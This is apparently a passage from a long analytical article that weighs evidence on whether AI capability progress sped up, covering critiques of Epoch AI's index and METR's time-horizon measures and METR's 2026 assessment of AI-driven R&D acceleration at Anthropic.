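For the ECI, he points to the many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. He finds that their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the statistical penalty that Epoch AI then applied to limit the slopes.

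Steeper benchmarks don't necessarily bend the index, because the ECI estimates each benchmark's slope, which removes the false kink in the earlier example of joined tests. Lewis accepts that the newer benchmarks may really be steeper and that the ECI may correctly allow for it, and he calls his evidence far from conclusive. Older benchmarks may also look shallow because most of the models tested on them scored near the maximum. Lewis didn't recalculate the index from only the older or only the newer benchmarks.

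His other concern is that the ECI may have come to measure something different. If new tests give more weight to reasoning, and new models are especially good at reasoning, their "general" capability will rise faster than it would have on the old mix of tests. Estimating the slopes doesn't solve this problem, because the ECI treats all benchmarks as measures of one underlying ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives this concern some support. It replaces the single ability with four, and places older question-answering tests on a separate axis from tests of multi-step computer work. That is compatible with a shift in what the ECI measures, but it doesn't establish that the shift caused the acceleration.

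This part of Lewis's argument is close to Epoch AI's own caution. If the new tests favoured mathematics and programming, progress in those fields did speed up, but it would be wrong to extend the result to capability in general.

Lewis makes a similar argument about METR's suite, which joins the short SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST tasks. An HCAST task resembles the 30-step task described earlier, in which every step has to succeed, so HCAST may separate models more sharply than SWAA does. Steady progress would then seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

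Lewis thinks SWAA and HCAST need different slopes, and he finds a sign of this in one of METR's own experiments. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and without them the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR attributes this to the shape of the logistic curve, which assumes that capable models almost never fail easy tasks. It lists separate slopes for different tasks as a reasonable change that it has not yet tried.

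Neither Epoch AI nor METR appears to have responded to Lewis directly, but some of their results count against his explanation of the time horizon. METR reports that leaving out the SWAA tasks changes its time horizons by less than 10%. A 10% change is about a seventh of a doubling, which is too little to explain the acceleration.

The dates also match poorly. Lewis puts the join at an average score of about 25%. In METR's older results, a version of GPT-3.5 averaged 21%, with a horizon of 36 seconds, and GPT-4 averaged 36%, with a horizon of about 5 minutes. The frontier had passed the join by March 2023, at least a year before the estimated breaks. Epoch AI's later study also found faster growth in time horizons using data from 2023 onwards, when frontier models were already past the join. There are few records from 2023, which leaves some doubt about the date, but the join looks unlikely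 to be the main cause.

SWAA matters more for the earlier pace, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do little else in the suite. According to METR's note, it makes little difference to the long-run slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. That holds between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, where the choice changes the slope by only about 20%. But between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the half-second figure gives 8.7 doublings and the three-second figure gives 6.1, a difference of more than 40%. An error in GPT-2's horizon can therefore change the estimated acceleration considerably, even if it has little effect on the long-run slope.

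Results on WeirdML V2 don't distinguish between the explanations. Lewis expects no false kink there because it is a single benchmark, with no join between old and new tests, and its slope is fairly shallow. Epoch AI expects no acceleration because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily have gone unnoticed.

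The mathematics index is a better test than the ECI because Epoch AI estimated a slope for each question rather than for each benchmark. Any distortion from uneven slopes should therefore be smaller, yet the index also accelerated. Lewis replies that its kink looks smaller, and that MATH Level 5, its only benchmark from before 2024, is 30–40% less steep than the others. The index also doesn't measure progress outside mathematics.

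Epoch AI has since changed its ECI calculation, which now estimates the typical spread of slopes from the data and no longer pulls every slope towards zero. This addresses one of Lewis's complaints, but the ECI still assumes that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve and measure the same ability.

The evidence makes a real acceleration in mathematics and programming more likely than a pure measurement artefact. However, the ECI and the time horizon do not confirm this independently. Both rely heavily on programming tasks, and according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon at the index's launch. At that rate, the ECI's change of pace is equivalent to the doubling time falling from about 220 days to 118, which is close to METR's own figures.

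### Proposed causes and their dates

People on the forum LessWrong have proposed several causes for the apparent speedup. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that people prefer, came too early to explain it. OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT by January 2022, more than two years before the estimated breakpoint. A secret breakthrough also seems unlikely, since several competing companies would have had to adopt it and keep it hidden.

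Reasoning models are a better explanation, especially if they brought a jump as well as a faster pace. But scores had begun to climb a few months before o1-preview. In May 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, raised the ECI record by 4 points. The interval for its score runs from 125 to 134, so the increase may be mostly noise.

Reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check could explain both the reasoning models and some of the progress before them. Companies may have used it to improve ordinary models before they released reasoning models. Some forum users suspect that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, because it was unusually good at programming when it came out in June 2024. Developers rarely publish their training methods in full, so outsiders can't tell when the practice became common.

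How long the faster pace should last depends on which of these causes is behind it. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argues that reinforcement learning began as a small share of the computing power that companies use for training, so they could increase it much faster than the total. If its share started at 1% and grew tenfold each year, it would take up all the computing power after two years, and could then grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, although it notes that AI systems might speed up research enough to prevent this. Using more computing power when models answer questions would have a similar limit, because the extra cost recurs with every answer.

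A commenter on the post thought that a slowdown was already visible in the 80% time horizons. These seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and return to their earlier slope after o3, though at a higher level. That would be a jump spread over several months rather than a lasting change in slope. But the pattern may be unreliable, because METR later found that failures on very easy tasks and errors in task lengths both push the 80% horizon down, and that fitting other reasonable curves raises it by as much as 100% for recent models.

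## Has AI progress sped up again since October 2025?

Anthropic's models seem to have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR published that estimate in November 2026, after studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks. Over roughly the same period, the best public models from all developers continued to improve at about the same pace as they had since 2024. Both findings can be right because they cover different sets of models.

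### A slope ratio for one company

Anthropic tracks its own progress with the AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that also uses internal benchmarks and can include unreleased Anthropic models. To look for a change of pace, an analyst picks a breakpoint and calculates the slope ratio, which is the pace after the breakpoint divided by the pace before it. A ratio of 2 means that one year after the breakpoint brought as much progress as two years before it.

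The ratio of the later pace to the earlier one can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the breakpoint. Suppose a company finishes one model each quarter, and each scores 3 points more than the last, except for one that scores 9 points more. Over two years the scores run 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 21, 24, 27, 30. The analyst measures the pace from the first score to the breakpoint, and from the breakpoint to the last score. If the breakpoint is the model that scored 12, the pace seems to rise from 12 points a year to 18, a ratio of 1.5. If it is the next model, which scored 21, the pace seems to fall from 16.8 points a year to 12, a ratio of 0.7.

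Fitting two separate lines that don't have to meet would recover the true ratio of 1 in this example. But this requires enough models on each side of the break, and a company may finish only a handful in a year.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest single departure from the earlier trend was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of users in spring 2026. If the earlier line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year and Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above it, the model arrived about 0.43 years, or five months, early. A ten-year discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense would have required a lead of 136 points, while the public ECI record rose by only about 46 points between December 2021 and August 2025.

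A lead of five months can still have a large effect on a slope ratio measured over a short period. If progress had otherwise continued at 13.6 points a year, a jump of 5.8 points, the size of Mythos Preview's, would have raised one year's gain to 19.4 points, a ratio of 1.4. A ratio of 1.9 requires a gain of about 25.8 points, which is 12.2 more than the old trend, so the jump would account for a little under half of the extra progress.

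Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, fell near the earlier trend line. It would make a line fitted to all of Anthropic's models less steep, but its result doesn't show that the company's frontier had declined. Together, the two models fit a jump better than a general change in the rate of progress. At the time, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone could argue from Anthropic's released models alone that capability jumped once, at Mythos, and the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the newer, unreleased models rule this out.

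### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any acceleration came from the company's use of AI in its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a roughly 100-page report.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, measures of training efficiency, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR is a non-profit funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

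The main statistical result is a slope ratio of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project came to think that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. Their wider range makes sense because the statistical interval covers scatter around the fitted lines but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

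The choice of data considerably affects the estimated acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in the system card (technical documentation) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR calls these Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Points at the end of a series strongly influence its slope, so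 METR's estimate relies heavily on three models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

The models' dates also matter. Brinsa notes that the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees is useful, since an unreleased model has no launch date. For a fair comparison, released models need the same kind of date. If they were instead dated by their public launch, two months after their internal one, a year of steady progress up to the newest internal model would appear to take ten months and look 1.2 times as fast.

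METR acknowledges that it may have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace were 25% higher than the measured baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and thinks the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

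The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because improvements tend to get harder to find and progress depends on ever more computing power. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who change their minds because of evidence they didn't expect are somewhat more credible than people who find what they predicted. But Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the METR team still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

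### Computing power, people or AI?

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, but that alone would not speed up progress. By a common rule of thumb, a model's score rises by a fixed amount each time its training computing power multiplies by a fixed factor. If computing power had been tripling each year, another tripling would only continue the old pace. Doubling the pace through computing power alone would have required a ninefold increase in a year. METR had Anthropic's figures for the growth of training compute in many areas of the company's work, and was confident that faster growth did not explain the acceleration.

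METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup but could not explain why it lasted. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because several breakthroughs in one year could keep the pace up, and outsiders cannot see whether that happened.

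The 80% may also leave out an important input. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the missing input is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, as distinct from the power that goes into training the final model. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. To double progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much, since 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5. If labour and R&D compute grow together, doubling both is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, and AI's share is smaller if some of the extra labour came from new employees. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below one half.

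His argument also suggests why the division is hard. He expects a company to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive, because each experiment is then worth more. In that case AI also contributed to the increase in R&D compute, but the formula includes only its contribution to labour. The two estimates partly measure different things: how much AI contributed directly, and how much slower progress would have been without it.

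Staff surveys don't settle the question. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If all research labour became that much more productive and R&D compute stayed the same, Greenblatt's formula would imply progress 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times as fast, well above what METR measured. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into a company's pace. METR (2026), a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already criticised the company's use of a small staff survey.

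Better evidence may exist, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them, but it admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that an exact account of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

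We can therefore be more confident in the slope ratio than in the explanation for it. Anthropic and METR have both published estimates of the ratio, and outsiders can at least compare them with the scores of released models. The only public support for the 80% figure is METR's own statement and a general argument about which causes could last.

### Why the public frontier looks steady

On Epoch AI's public index, the record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 15.5 for the period after its April 2024 breakpoint.

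| Series | Developers | Includes unreleased models? | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record, GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | all | no | about 1.0 |
| AECI, Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic | not the newest | 1.7 |
| AECI, METR's estimate | Anthropic | yes | 1.9 |

The earlier period in the first row begins in April 2024. A rate calculated from two models is also imprecise. If each score typically has an error of 2 points, the rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points a year, and the data are compatible with a rate of about 11 to 21 points a year. A doubling, to 31 points a year, is well outside that range, but an increase of 30%, the low end of METR's judgement, would be within it.

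Delays in release could explain part of the difference. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, cites chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026.

Delay alone does not reconcile the two series, however. Suppose that the whole frontier sped up to 1.9 times its old pace in October 2025, and that every improvement reached the public four months later. Public progress would then have continued at the old pace for about six of the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and at the new pace for about seven. The average would have been about 1.5 times the old pace, or 23 points a year, compared with the 16 observed. For delay to explain the remaining difference, it would have had to grow considerably over the year.

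Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind the leader can improve much faster than the frontier without setting a record. If Anthropic gained 10 points more than the frontier in a year but began 10 points behind, it would only have drawn level. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 with other companies' models included would fit this explanation, since it suggests the acceleration was weaker across the industry than at Anthropic.

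Revenue shows how such a difference between companies can make a total accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the combined revenue rose, the total would have grown faster even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

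Finally, the indexes use different tests. The AECI includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which might be more sensitive than public ones to the newest models' strengths. They might also be closer to what the company is training its models to do. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the item-by-item results.

The public evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that progress across the whole public frontier doubled in speed after GPT-5. But we can infer little from it about the three unreleased models, so it doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic.

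### Has AI doubled the pace?

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. A slope ratio of 2 would not meet it by itself, because some of the increase could have other causes. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7. If the pace tripled, the same share would give 3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.1. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore includes values on both sides of the threshold.

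This helps explain why Anthropic's statements during 2026 seem to conflict. In its public August risk report, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

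In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. On 9 November it reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two November statements are compatible. The first concerned one released model, while the second was based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statement to investors is therefore partly a forecast and adds little independent evidence that AI has already doubled the pace.

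### What later readings could show

Analysts will be able to tell a jump from a kink if they keep the breakpoint fixed and repeat the calculation as more data arrive. The table shows three invented cases in which a company gains 3 points a quarter before the breakpoint. In the first, it gains 6 extra points once and then returns to its old pace. In the second, its pace permanently doubles. In the third, each quarter's gain is one point larger than the last, as might happen if better AI kept speeding up research.

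| Slope ratio, measured from the breakpoint | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Kink | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Smooth acceleration | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

At six months, the jump and the kink give the same ratio. After a year, the kink and the smooth acceleration are hard to tell apart. METR's estimate covers about one year, so the October 2027 reading should be much more informative than the October 2026 one. A fall in the ratio to about 1.4 by then would point to a passing jump or a series of small ones. A ratio still near 1.9 would support a lasting kink, and a clearly higher one would suggest that the acceleration was reinforcing itself. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks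 had changed several times during the work.

The public index could provide an earlier check. The record would rise from 167 in September 2026 to about 175 by March 2027 at its recent pace of 16 points a year, or to about 182 at 1.9 times that pace. That 7-point gap should be visible even with errors of 2 points per model. If Anthropic releases versions of Models 2, 3 and 4, their scores would also show whether they are as far ahead on public tests as on the AECI.

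A measure that shares no tests with either index would be even more valuable. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published a history of its pretraining perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI also proposed that other companies do the same. A bend in that series at the same date would be hard to attribute to the choice of benchmarks. If there were no bend, that would be harder to interpret, because perplexity doesn't capture improvements from later stages of training.

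Deliberate delays will make the next measurements harder to interpret. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify either pretraining date. If all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks and otherwise continued at 1.9 times the old pace, the ratio for that year would be about 1.7. A six-week delay could therefore explain a modest fall in the ratio in 2027, but not a fall to 1.2 or 1.3.
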